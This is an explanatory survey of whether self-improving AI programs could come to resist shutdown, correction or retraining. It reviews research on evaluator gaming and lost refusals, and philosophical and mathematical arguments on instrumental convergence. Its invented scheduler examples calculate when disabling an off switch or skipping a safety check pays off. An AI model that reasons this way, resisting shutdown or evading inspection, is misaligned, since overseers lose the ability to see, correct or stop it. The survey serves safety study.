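# Self-preservation in self-improving programs

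## What a self-improving program is, and how it could come to act for itself

A self-improving program is a computer program that changes its own code, settings or memory to do its task better, and then runs in the changed form. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to write a program like a child's mind and then educate it, and to I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would far surpass human intelligence. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that kept getting better at improving itself. Researchers have since built programs that use language models to rewrite large parts of themselves, including the part that does the rewriting, through a hundred or more rounds.

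The safety question is whether such a program could come to protect itself, its goal or its scoring method against the people who run it, even though nobody wrote that aim into it. Self-preservation here means behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses a system's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever causes that behaviour.

Plenty of software changes itself without improving. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection but still do what they did before, which Yampolskiy classes as mere self-modification. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) requires that a change persist and alter how the agent behaves later, which excludes a chatbot that corrects an answer when a user complains. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds that the improvement loop must run without a person,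 though it may use outside graders or other models.

### The parts, and which of them the program can edit

A self-improving program has four parts. The task solver does the job that the developers care about. The modifier writes changed versions of the program. The evaluator, a test or scoring function, scores each version. The selection rule determines from those scores, without human involvement, which versions the system keeps and builds on.

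*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which these parts are easy to tell apart. It starts from one short program built around a language model with a command line and a file editor. The starting modifier gets a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase, along with the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left. In each round, the selection rule draws a parent from an archive of earlier versions, and the parent writes a changed copy of itself. The evaluator then scores the copy on a set of tasks, such as coding exercises or predicting whether a conference accepted a paper. Any copy that runs joins the archive, but a high score raises its chance of being drawn as a parent, and already having many offspring lowers it.

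Unlike its predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine, this system can rewrite its whole modifier, including prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the order of steps. The evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds and (in the main experiments) the selection rule are closed. Zhang and colleagues closed them for safety, to prevent the program from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. They also write that later systems might modify the evaluation, the computing environment and eventually the hardware. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the experiments fall short of full openness because of the closed parts. Developers who want more improvement therefore have a motive to open the same parts they would close to keep control of the program.

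In one side experiment, Zhang and colleagues began by selecting parents at random and let the newest version in the archive rewrite the selection rule. Within a few rounds of every run, the program had replaced random selection with a standard formula that balances choosing high-scoring versions against trying those rarely selected. Test scores averaged 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the researchers' handwritten rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Some later formulas included a bonus for recent versions. Nothing suggests that any version added this to favour itself, but a program that writes its own selection rule does influence whether its lineage continues. A program that cannot change the rule can influence this only by scoring well.

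Preventing a program from changing its evaluator does not make the evaluation fully reliable. In many of the designs that Yang and colleagues review, the model judges its own training data and answers, so the program is partly its own evaluator. Even when a program cannot change the evaluator, it can engage in objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the developers meant the score to measure. Zhang and colleagues hid their final test tasks from the program, and they point out that this keeps the answers from leaking but that the program could still game the scores used during the run.

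### Code, memory and weights

Developers can follow some kinds of change far better than others. When a program edits its code, they can compare the old and new versions line by line, although *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that self-changing programs become less predictable and their errors harder to find. Developers can also read changes to memory and instructions, such as notes on past tasks or a rewritten prompt, but the effect of these changes depends on how a language model responds to them. Changes to weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a language model responds, are nearly unreadable, and developers learn their effects mostly by testing the model again.

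A single system can improve its parts in different ways. In *RSIFlow* (2026), the modifier can update the task solver's weights, its finished work and its harness, meaning the skills, planning steps and actions that surround the model. The modifier's own weights never change, so it improves only through edits to its own harness.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program can lose good conduct its developers trained into it even when its weights stay fixed. The researchers had a coding agent with fixed weights work through three rounds of software problems and write down strategies from its experience. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the three rounds, but only 54.4% afterwards, when it could consult its notes. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Changing the weights had a similar effect. The researchers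 ran 200 steps of self-training on two small models, tested them every ten steps, and found that the rate of safe answers drifted downward.

Neither experiment involved shutdown, but both are relevant to it because developers train programs to refuse harmful requests and to accept correction, and the task score measures neither behavior. If a program can stop refusing harmful requests while improving at its task, it could presumably also stop accepting correction, though Shao and colleagues did not test that.

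### Goals, oversight and interests

A program's objective is the quantity its developers build or train it to increase. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because doing so helps achieve a final goal. Developers can look up the objective because it is part of the design, but they have to infer from what the program does whether it has a final goal at all, and whether that goal matches the objective.

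Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. The usual example is staying in operation, which Stephen Omohundro had already listed among the "drives" of advanced AI in 2008.

Oversight is the developers' ability to see what a system does and to correct, pause or stop it. A developer may have some of these abilities without the others, such as being able to watch a program but not stop it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Of their further requirements, the most important for a self-improving program is that its shutdown behaviour carries over when it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. A program that accepts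 shutdown but writes a successor that does not would fail this requirement. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. This definition also excludes a program that obeys every order it receives but has persuaded its overseer not to give unwelcome ones.

In this subject, saying that a program acts "in its own interests" describes its behaviour, and does not imply that it has feelings, fears being switched off or is aware. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines "incentive" in a similar way. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance, and a learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. Both conditions concern scores and actions, so an observer can check them without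 settling what goes on inside the learner.

### One scheduler, two routes

Self-preserving behaviour could arise without anyone asking for it. In an invented example, a program schedules jobs on a company's computers and finishes 10 an hour. Once a day, a safety check pauses it for 2 hours while the developers inspect it. Its objective is to finish as many jobs as possible, and it improves itself by the loop above.

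**The selection route.** With the check in place, the scheduler runs 22 hours a day and finishes 220 jobs. While tidying the start-up code, the modifier happens to delete the line that calls the check. The new version runs 24 hours a day and finishes 240 jobs. The evaluator counts jobs, so the new version scores 9% higher, and the selection rule uses it as the base for later versions. The change is selected much as herbicide resistance is in weeds, without any part of the program representing shutdown, the developers or even the check.

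How fast this happens depends on the rule. Under the formula in *Hyperagents*, a version with score α gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where m is the average of the three best scores so far and n is the number of working offspring the version already has. Suppose the archive holds three ordinary schedulers and the one that skips the check, none of them with offspring, and let the score be the share of 240 jobs finished. The ordinary versions score 0.917 and the new one 1, which makes m about 0.944. The new version then has a 33% chance of being the next parent, and each ordinary one 22%. That is a modest edge, but it returns in every round, and any descendant that inherits the missing line has it too.

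The selection route requires little of the program. The modifier must be able to edit the line that calls the check, some variant must lose that line, and the evaluator must count the time spent on the check against the score. It also requires that nobody reads the change and restores the line. If the developers counted jobs per hour of running time instead, both versions would score 10, and losing the line would give no advantage.

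Krueger and colleagues produced the same kind of effect in a small experiment on foresight rather than shutdown. Their learner played a repeated game against its own previous move. Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. They set the learner to count only the present reward, so it should have defected every time, and under ordinary training it nearly always did. Then they added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners now often cooperated, giving up present reward for later reward. The foresight came from the outer loop, since each learner's policy was a single number, its tendency to defect, and could not contain a plan.

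Q-learning, a common learning method, settled into cooperation in three of five runs without an outer loop, so selection is not the only source of such unexpected behavior. The effect nearly disappeared when Krueger and colleagues kept moving the learners between copies of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to another learner. The same remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

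**The planning route.** Now let the scheduler be an agent that predicts the results of its actions and picks the action with the most expected jobs. It has 1,000 jobs ahead of it, and it estimates a 30% chance that the developers will stop it after 100. If it leaves the off switch alone, it can expect

0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 100 = 730 jobs.

Disabling the switch takes as long as 5 jobs but ensures that the agent can finish the other 995, so the agent disables it. Staying in operation has become an instrumental goal, even though the agent's final goal is only to finish jobs.

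Even a small chance of being stopped can favor disabling the switch. If that chance is p, the scheduler completes an average of 1,000 − 900p jobs by leaving the switch alone, so disabling it completes more whenever p is above 5/900, or about 0.6%. The result depends more on the chance that the attempt fails. If the developers respond to a failed attempt by stopping the scheduler after 95 jobs, trying to disable the switch yields more jobs on average only when it succeeds more than about 71% of the time.

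The planning route assumes much more about the program than the selection route does. The scheduler must have a model of the world that includes the switch, the developers and its own future output. It must pursue finished jobs as a final goal, with nothing in that goal counting against disabling the switch, and it must be able to reach the switch. But this route doesn't need a history of lucky variants, so a planner could disable the switch on its first day, in a situation no evaluator had scored.

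Some cases lie between the two. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down outdoors and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Outdoor work therefore yields about 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns by trial and error may come to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it. It learns to prefer indoor work partly because the interruptions reduce its reward outdoors, without any plan to avoid them.

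The two schedulers also take different abilities away from their developers. With the variant that skips the check, the developers can no longer see what the program is doing. In practice they also lose much of their ability to correct it, since developers who have stopped inspecting a program do not know what to correct. They can still stop it if they think to use the switch. With the planner, the check still runs on time every day and its results show the developers that the switch is dead, but they can no longer stop the program. If installing a new version requires stopping it, they cannot correct it either.

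A language model inside a selection loop could take both routes at once, and either route might remove the same line of code. One way to tell them apart is to change the incentives. If the developers credibly promise the planner that they will not stop it during the next 1,000 jobs, it can expect to complete 1,000 jobs by leaving the switch alone and 995 by disabling it, so it should immediately start leaving the switch alone. The variant that lost its safety check by accident will keep skipping the check despite the promise, until the scoring changes or somebody restores the line.

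## The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to stay in operation

The scheduler that plans ahead disables its off switch because a stopped scheduler finishes no jobs. A program for translating novels or finding new alloys could reason the same way. If so, we could expect advanced AI systems to preserve themselves even if we didn't know what they were for. The informal version of this argument dates from 2007. Philosophers have recently analyzed it closely, and they mostly find that it has some truth but supports a weaker conclusion than the original one.

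### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) considered whether a program would still behave as its makers intended after many generations of self-improvement. He argued that such programs would at least become predictable, because self-improvement would push them all towards one design, which he took from John von Neumann's work on economics. He expected them to show four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In March 2008 he presented the argument at an AI conference in Memphis, using a chess-playing robot as his example. The transcript appeared as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*.

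The talk starts by defining an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. This definition applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. A powerful system can also act to change its own software or hardware. For the chess robot, such a change is unusually valuable because a better search algorithm improves every future game. So the robot has a reason to improve itself even if its designers never wanted a self-improving program. Omohundro did not think that barriers to self-modification would work for long. A robot without access to its own code could build a second machine to run the improved version, or add a new layer of software on top of its fixed code and improve that layer.

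The robot's changes to itself affect all its later games, which makes them risky as well as valuable. A mistake that altered its goal would spoil all those games, judged by its current goal. The robot therefore has a reason to model itself in detail and specify its goal exactly before it edits anything.

If the owners also want the robot to play checkers, it needs a way to weigh one game against the other. Economists represent such preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes that action. Omohundro relies on a theorem that if an agent doesn't behave as if it maximised expected utility, it can lose resources without gaining anything it values. He gives the example of someone with inconsistent preferences, who prefers Memphis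 to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If this traveller pays 100 dollars for each move to a preferred city, three moves cost 300 dollars and lead back to the starting city.

Market competition and natural selection remove inconsistencies in preferences only where others are already exploiting them. A system that examines its own design could look for every weakness it might have and remove all those that take few resources to fix. Omohundro therefore expected self-improvement to produce more consistent preferences than markets or evolution have produced in people and animals.

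Once the robot has a consistent goal, it has a reason to protect itself. An unplugged robot plays no chess, so any course of action that lets people unplug it scores very low by the robot's own measure. More computing power and money would mean more or better chess, so the robot also has a reason to acquire them. If its owners rewrote its goal to favour checkers, it would play less chess, so it has a reason, under its present goal, to avoid the rewrite.

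In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argues that if a roboticist keeps trying to unplug a chess-playing robot, the robot has a reason to kill the roboticist, since its utility function counts chess wins and gives murder no negative weight. The robot would also back up its data and spread copies of itself over distant places. However, staying in operation can conflict with keeping the same goal. Omohundro notes that a system facing certain shutdown might accept a new goal that keeps part of the old one.

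The step to consistent preferences is the weakest. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends much of the argument but doubts that optimisation turns every capable agent into a maximiser of expected utility. This doubt is stronger for the self-improving programs that researchers build. In a system like the one in *Hyperagents*, an inconsistency that doesn't lower the test score can persist for any number of rounds, unless the language model that rewrites the code happens to detect it. Such a program is more like an evolving species than like the self-inspecting system Omohundro had in mind.

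Consistency also doesn't determine an agent's goal, since an agent could consistently prefer to be off. The chess robot is a convenient example because its goal is to win as many games as possible, and more running time always helps it do that.

### Bostrom's thesis, and what to call the behaviour

Bostrom's 2012 thesis about agents in general states that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values, and he lists five: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Knowing that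 a system is intelligent therefore does not reveal its goals, but the convergence thesis is supposed to make some predictions about its behaviour possible anyway.

The thesis makes one claim about what would be useful to an agent and another about what agents will do. Both are hedged, since "a wide range" of goals need not be most goals.

Omohundro defines his drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. According to *Instrumental succession* (2026), some readers objected that "drive", like his uses of "want" and "try", implies human desire, and Bostrom spoke of instrumental values for a similar reason. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, rejects both terms. An agent that maximises utility has one goal, and in his view acquiring resources or preventing shutdown is just an action it takes when its calculations favour it. He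 calls such behaviour "unintended instrumental actions".

Calling self-preservation a drive implies that it is the default and should appear in every capable goal-directed system unless the designers have built in something to counteract it. This claim is hard to refute, because when a system lets its developers switch it off, a defender can always suppose that something was counteracting the drive. The claim can be tested only if its defender specifies beforehand what would count as counteracting it.

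As Bostrom words the argument, an agent has an instrumental reason to stay in operation only when doing so would help with its goal. A program that has finished its task, or will finish it before the shutdown, therefore has no such reason to resist.

On Hibbard's account, developers who want to stop a program from trying to survive would have to change what it maximises, because they should not expect to find a separate urge to survive that they could simply remove. Hibbard thinks people cannot describe their values adequately in rules, and proposes that AI systems learn those values statistically. His account also covers harmful actions that are not on any list of drives. For example, a chess machine facing a stronger machine may calculate that its best move is to smash the opponent.

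If the developers credibly promise not to stop the planning scheduler, Bostrom and Hibbard would both predict that it leaves the switch alone. Someone who speaks of drives can predict the same, but only by counting the promise as something that contradicts the drive. None of the three arguments covers the scheduler that lost its safety check through a lucky edit, because it does not choose means to an end. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) extends the drives to bacteria and insect hives, but its derivation starts from a system that can foresee the effects of its actions.

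### From "it would help" to "it will try"

The same 2016 post reduces the argument to one conditional. If your goal is to play good chess, and you would play no chess once turned off, then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, while some adults in his audiences stood up and shouted. He allows for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but thinks they are irrelevant to most real systems. The conditional is hard to dispute for an agent that wants only to play chess. But it concerns what an agent should do, and critics of instrumental convergence have focused on the inference from that to what agents will do.

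Something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him with his aims, yet he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take, and he might well fail. Likewise, an agent that would benefit from staying in operation still has to consider what it would have to give up to do so, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and what happens if it fails, which was the decisive risk in the scheduler's case.

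Some people have told Gallow that these costs would be small for a superintelligence. He answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open. This answer works for costs such as time away from a favourite activity, but less well for the risk of failure, which depends on the agent's abilities and the developers' precautions and presumably falls as the agent becomes more capable.

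In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning also requires an account of what it means to help, or promote, a goal. He examines accounts that define promotion as making a goal more likely to be achieved and accounts that define it in terms of fit, and concludes that neither kind supports dangerous convergence.

One difficulty with probability is that whether an option promotes a goal can depend on what it is compared with. If the scheduler leaves the switch alone, it can expect to finish 730 jobs, which is more than the 100 it would finish if the developers were certain to stop it, but fewer than the 995 it would finish with the switch disabled. The scheduler does not need to choose a comparison, because it ranks all its options by expected jobs and takes the best. The difficulty arises for a thesis that covers every kind of agent,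 including those that do not choose by such a ranking.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lays out the argument step by step. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent would improve its chances of achieving its goal by preserving itself. Agents with such goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation, and so to avoid shutdown. His main objection is that an agent may have many final goals, including respect for people's preferences and concern for their well-being, and what serves one goal may damage another. Predicting what the agent will do would require knowing all of its goals, how much weight each has, and how the agent trades them off.

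A second goal can keep the scheduler from disabling the switch, but only if it has enough weight. Suppose the scheduler also has the goal of obeying its developers, and counts disabling the switch as a loss equal to some number of jobs. With a 30% chance of a stop, disabling the switch gains 995 − 730 = 265 jobs, so the scheduler leaves the switch alone only if it counts disobedience as a loss of more than 265. If a stop is certain, the gain rises to 895 jobs. A scheduler that counts disobedience as a loss of 500 would therefore leave the switch alone when the chance of a stop is 30%, but disable it when a stop is certain. A program with a goal that conflicts with self-preservation can look safe in ordinary tests and still resist being stopped when more is at stake.

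Thorstad also objects to arguments about human extinction. These arguments require agents to resist shutdown even when their actions, if not stopped, would lead to an existential catastrophe, but such a catastrophe would frustrate a great many final goals. The objection matters less to whether a self-improving program would protect itself, because a program that evades a routine inspection has already weakened oversight, whether or not a catastrophe is expected.

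Defenders can accept much of this. Omohundro himself recommends building cooperative goals into autonomous systems, which assumes that other goals can outweigh self-protection. He disagrees with Thorstad mainly about how often that will happen without careful design. In 2016 he also warned that simple remedies tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form. For instance, a scheduler that counts only the disabling of its off switch as a loss could persuade its developers never to press it.

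Another way to answer the objection is to argue separately for the missing premise about goals. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat instrumental convergence as one of several challenges to the hope that people will manage to give AI systems human values. They also argue that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human goals, and that existing alignment techniques have a discouraging record. The argument then no longer relies on convergence alone, but it does depend on claims about training that need their own evidence.

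### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

One objection applies more directly to the chess robot's resistance to a new goal than to its resistance to being unplugged. Philosophers distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis relies only on means-rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that means-rationality never requires an agent to keep its goal. An agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time it stops pursuing the old goal, it no longer has that goal.

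A critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a certain button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. She paints all day and does not press the button. On the second day the wall stays unfinished, but she no longer wants it blue. Southan and his co-authors would say she was never irrational. The critic thinks she was irrational on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall but did not take a step she knew was necessary.

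Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply. They hold that means-rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when they fail. The critic answers that skipping a necessary means is irrational whether or not the agent still cares about the goal by then.

For an agent like the chess robot, the critic seems to be right. The robot scores whole futures by the number of games it wins in them, so a rewrite that leads to fewer games gets a low score at the moment when the robot decides whether to allow it. In symbols, an agent of this kind picks the action that maximises the expected value of

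V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the future states of the world and V₀ is the goal it has now. One could instead imagine an agent that scores each state by the goal it will have at the time, V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) and so on. This second agent has no reason to protect V₀. But as another participant in the discussion observes, it would want to change its goal immediately to one that is very easy to satisfy, which would hardly suit its developers. Mathematical models of programs that can rewrite their own goals make this difference precise.

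In the same exchange Southan describes the claim as narrow. He agrees that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and he does not predict that AI systems will drop their goals. He also grants that an AI might protect its goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental convergence. The paper therefore gives developers little reassurance, even if its argument succeeds. The argument may also apply too broadly, since a switched-off agent has no goals either. By the same reasoning, an agent that let someone switch it off halfway through its task would never have failed at a goal it had at the time. Few people would conclude that an agent has no instrumental reason to finish its task.

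Omohundro had already allowed a few exceptions to goal protection, in which an agent changes its goal because the change serves the goal it currently has. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. In a conflict, an agent might gain from adopting a real desire for revenge and showing it to its opponent, because this would make its threat to retaliate credible.

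### What to expect when nobody knows the goal

Thorstad's objection leaves open what to expect from an agent whose goals are unknown. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out is assigned a number for how well it would satisfy her. Before the draw, every world has the same average number, values above and below the average are equally likely, and learning one world's number reveals nothing about another's. Gallow makes these assumptions for the sake of argument, and notes that an AI trained for a task may well be more likely to want to perform it.

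In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. This includes a choice between shutdown and staying in operation, if no further choices follow. Every desire that makes staying in operation the better act has an equally likely opposite that makes it the worse one.

With more options or several stages, Gallow does find biases. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the chance that an act A is her best option rises with

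‖P_A‖ = √(P_A(W₁)² + P_A(W₂)² + …),

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if she does A. An act that is certain to bring about one world has the value 1, and an act that leaves four worlds equally likely has the value 0.5. The certain act is more often the best of several because its worth to her is spread more widely, and it is more often the worst for the same reason. This bias gives self-preservation no clear support. Gallow remarks that keeping a new and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

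Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose that she can either keep them and then choose between outcomes a and b, or change them so that she will certainly choose a. If she keeps them, she can pick the better of two results instead of being left with a third. If the three results are independent draws from the same distribution, she prefers to keep her desires two times out of three. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and notes that Sia may resist a shutdown meant to change what she wants. Goal preservation could therefore lead an agent to preserve itself even if it had no other reason to stay in operation.

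Finally, Sia favours choices that allow more choices later. In one example, she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose a different prize tomorrow. If there are five prizes, today's is her favourite one time in five, so she waits four times in five. Accepting shutdown resembles taking today's prize, so one might conclude that she will usually try to stay on.

Gallow gives a counterexample to this conclusion, based on a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Since playing opens up more later choices, a Sia with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. So a bias towards future choices is not the same as a bias towards survival. But the example depends on the safe option closing off all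 later choices. In most shutdown cases, an agent has more choices ahead if it stays in operation, so the same bias favours staying on.

One complaint was that Gallow's one-off choices include nothing like putting oneself in a better position for later. Gallow replied online that he had started with the easy cases and then extended the results to choices made in several stages. He also said that he wanted to prove things about every decision Sia could face, rather than about one model. His reply defends the mathematics but doesn't show which kinds of decision are common, and he assigns no probabilities to them.

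Tarsney finds more support for convergence by treating survival as a form of power. He represents an agent's prospects as the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery assigns probabilities to final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery that the other offers and at least one more. He then asks which of two positions an agent with random goals would choose. His assumptions about how those goals are drawn are weaker than Gallow's. They favour no outcome in advance, rule out no assignment of utilities, and make it almost certain that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

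Under these assumptions, the agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. That position offers a larger set of lotteries, which contains everything in the smaller set, so its best lottery is never worse, and for some goals it is better. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, because whatever the agent's goal is, the larger set lets it shift a little probability towards an outcome it likes better.

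Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, which is whatever happens without it. With some idealisation, a surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other lotteries to choose from. Survival therefore always gives an agent more power, typically in the stronger sense that attracts almost every agent.

The result also bears on whether an agent will try to stay on when doing so is useful to it. An agent that prefers staying on will accept some risk to secure it. Suppose staying on has a utility of 0.8, shutdown 0.5, and a failed attempt to prevent shutdown 0. If the chance of failure is p, the attempt has an expected utility of 0.8 × (1 − p), so the agent will make it whenever p is below 37.5%. Tarsney proves that some such limit exists for any agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position. The limit depends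 on the agent's goals, and he leaves the calculation of such probabilities to later research.

Much of the difference from Gallow comes from the idealisation that an idle agent and a switched-off agent have the same effect on the world. Gallow lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about. An agent that wants its developers' shutdown order carried out can get this only by shutting down, not by sitting idle, so staying on no longer offers everything that shutdown offers. The proof that survival gives more power then fails, although an agent could still prefer survival on other grounds. Developers who want a corrigible program are in effect trying to produce an agent of this kind.

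Tarsney considers agents that are averse to seeking power, and accepts that such an aversion rules out any claim that an agent is certain to choose more power. But if nobody knows the agent's goals, an attraction to power seems as likely as an aversion to it, so random agents might still choose more power on balance. This partly answers Thorstad, but only for agents whose goals are unknown. If training reliably produced the aversion, attraction and aversion would no longer be equally likely.

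The result also does not cover the many choices in which neither position offers everything the other does. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that finds nine outcomes excellent and one terrible would prefer the first position, while an agent that cares about only one outcome would prefer the second, which can give that outcome a 25% chance instead of 11%. Tarsney uses a case of this form to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

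If an agent could gain nearly complete control over what happens, almost any goal would give it a reason to do so. If agents instead operate among many others of similar strength, seeking power usually carries risks and closes off other options, and Tarsney expects convergence to predict relatively little. Staying in operation is a more modest aim, and an agent may be able to secure it with one edit to a start-up file. The strength of its reason to make that edit depends on its goals, which developers influence through training, and Tarsney offers no argument that the goals of real AI systems resemble goals picked at random.

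## Mathematical models of shutdown

The informal argument refers to "a wide range of goals" without defining the set of possible goals. A mathematical model has to define that set and state its other assumptions about the agent, so critics can identify exactly which assumption they reject. Some models derive shutdown avoidance from general assumptions, while others are designs for an agent that would accept being shut down. A self-improving program is a harder test of these designs than an ordinary program because it would also have to build the same acceptance into its next version.

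### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent takes the actions that bring it the most reward over time.

Suppose such an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three places, any of which it can settle in for good. Each of these four end states has a random reward from the same range. An agent that wants the highest average reward in the long run goes to the end state with the highest reward. Each end state is equally likely to have it, so shutdown is best one time in four. If the room had 99 places, shutdown would be best one time in a hundred.

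In the theorem, "most reward functions" refers to a count, so no random draws are needed. For example, a reward function might give 8 to shutdown and 5, 2 and 1 to the three places on the open side. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four states. Shutdown gets the 8 in six of them, and a place on the open side gets it in the other 18. The theorem is that, whatever the starting numbers, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the open side as favour shutdown. If shutdown is best under some reward function, exchanging its reward with that of a place on the open side makes the open side best, so every function that favours shutdown has its own partner that favours the open side.

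Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets only one draw. The room has a power of 3/4, the expected best of three draws. The option with more power is usually the better choice, but Turner and colleagues construct a case in which it is a detour that is worthwhile under only a third of reward functions.

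An agent's preference also depends on how far ahead it looks. An agent that counts only its next reward compares the shutdown state with the doorway of the room and is equally likely to prefer either. The long-run result applies to any world in which the agent cannot leave the shutdown state but could instead remain in any of several other states. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes possible. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble its real scoring.

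These results do not give the probability that a trained system will avoid shutdown. The theorem covers optimal agents in finite, fully observable worlds, but Turner and colleagues note that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and most real tasks are only partly observable. They also state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power. Nor do 18 shuffles out of 24 mean a 75% chance that the next scheduler will resist its off switch, because the count gives every shuffle the same weight, whereas developers choose a reward for a purpose and training favours some goals over others.

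In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to model trained systems more closely. As Thorstad describes their model, an agent has learned some reward function that fits its training, and every function that fits is equally likely. The agent then meets a situation unlike any in training, where nothing it learned constrains the rewards. The swapping argument therefore applies again, and the more alternatives to shutdown there are, the less likely shutdown is to be the best option.

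### Whether the count predicts anything

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the count with a variation on the fork that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three places, the best outcome lies in Dreamland three times in four. The count would then imply that developers can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. The natural reply is that a capable agent would regard nine ways of counting sheep as much the same, but this gives up on counting states, and the original result depended on counting shutdown as one state and the alternatives as several.

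This seems to me the most damaging of Thorstad's objections.

The theorem holds, but its implications for real systems depend on how the modeller divides the world into states, and the model gives no rule for doing this.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without counting anything. If an agent regards its goal as settled and the goal takes time to achieve, any chance that people will stop the agent lowers how much of the goal it can expect to achieve. This is essentially the chess robot argument with its assumptions written out, and Dreamland does not affect it. It is narrower, since it covers only agents that must keep running to achieve their goals. Clark concedes that predicting behaviour requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

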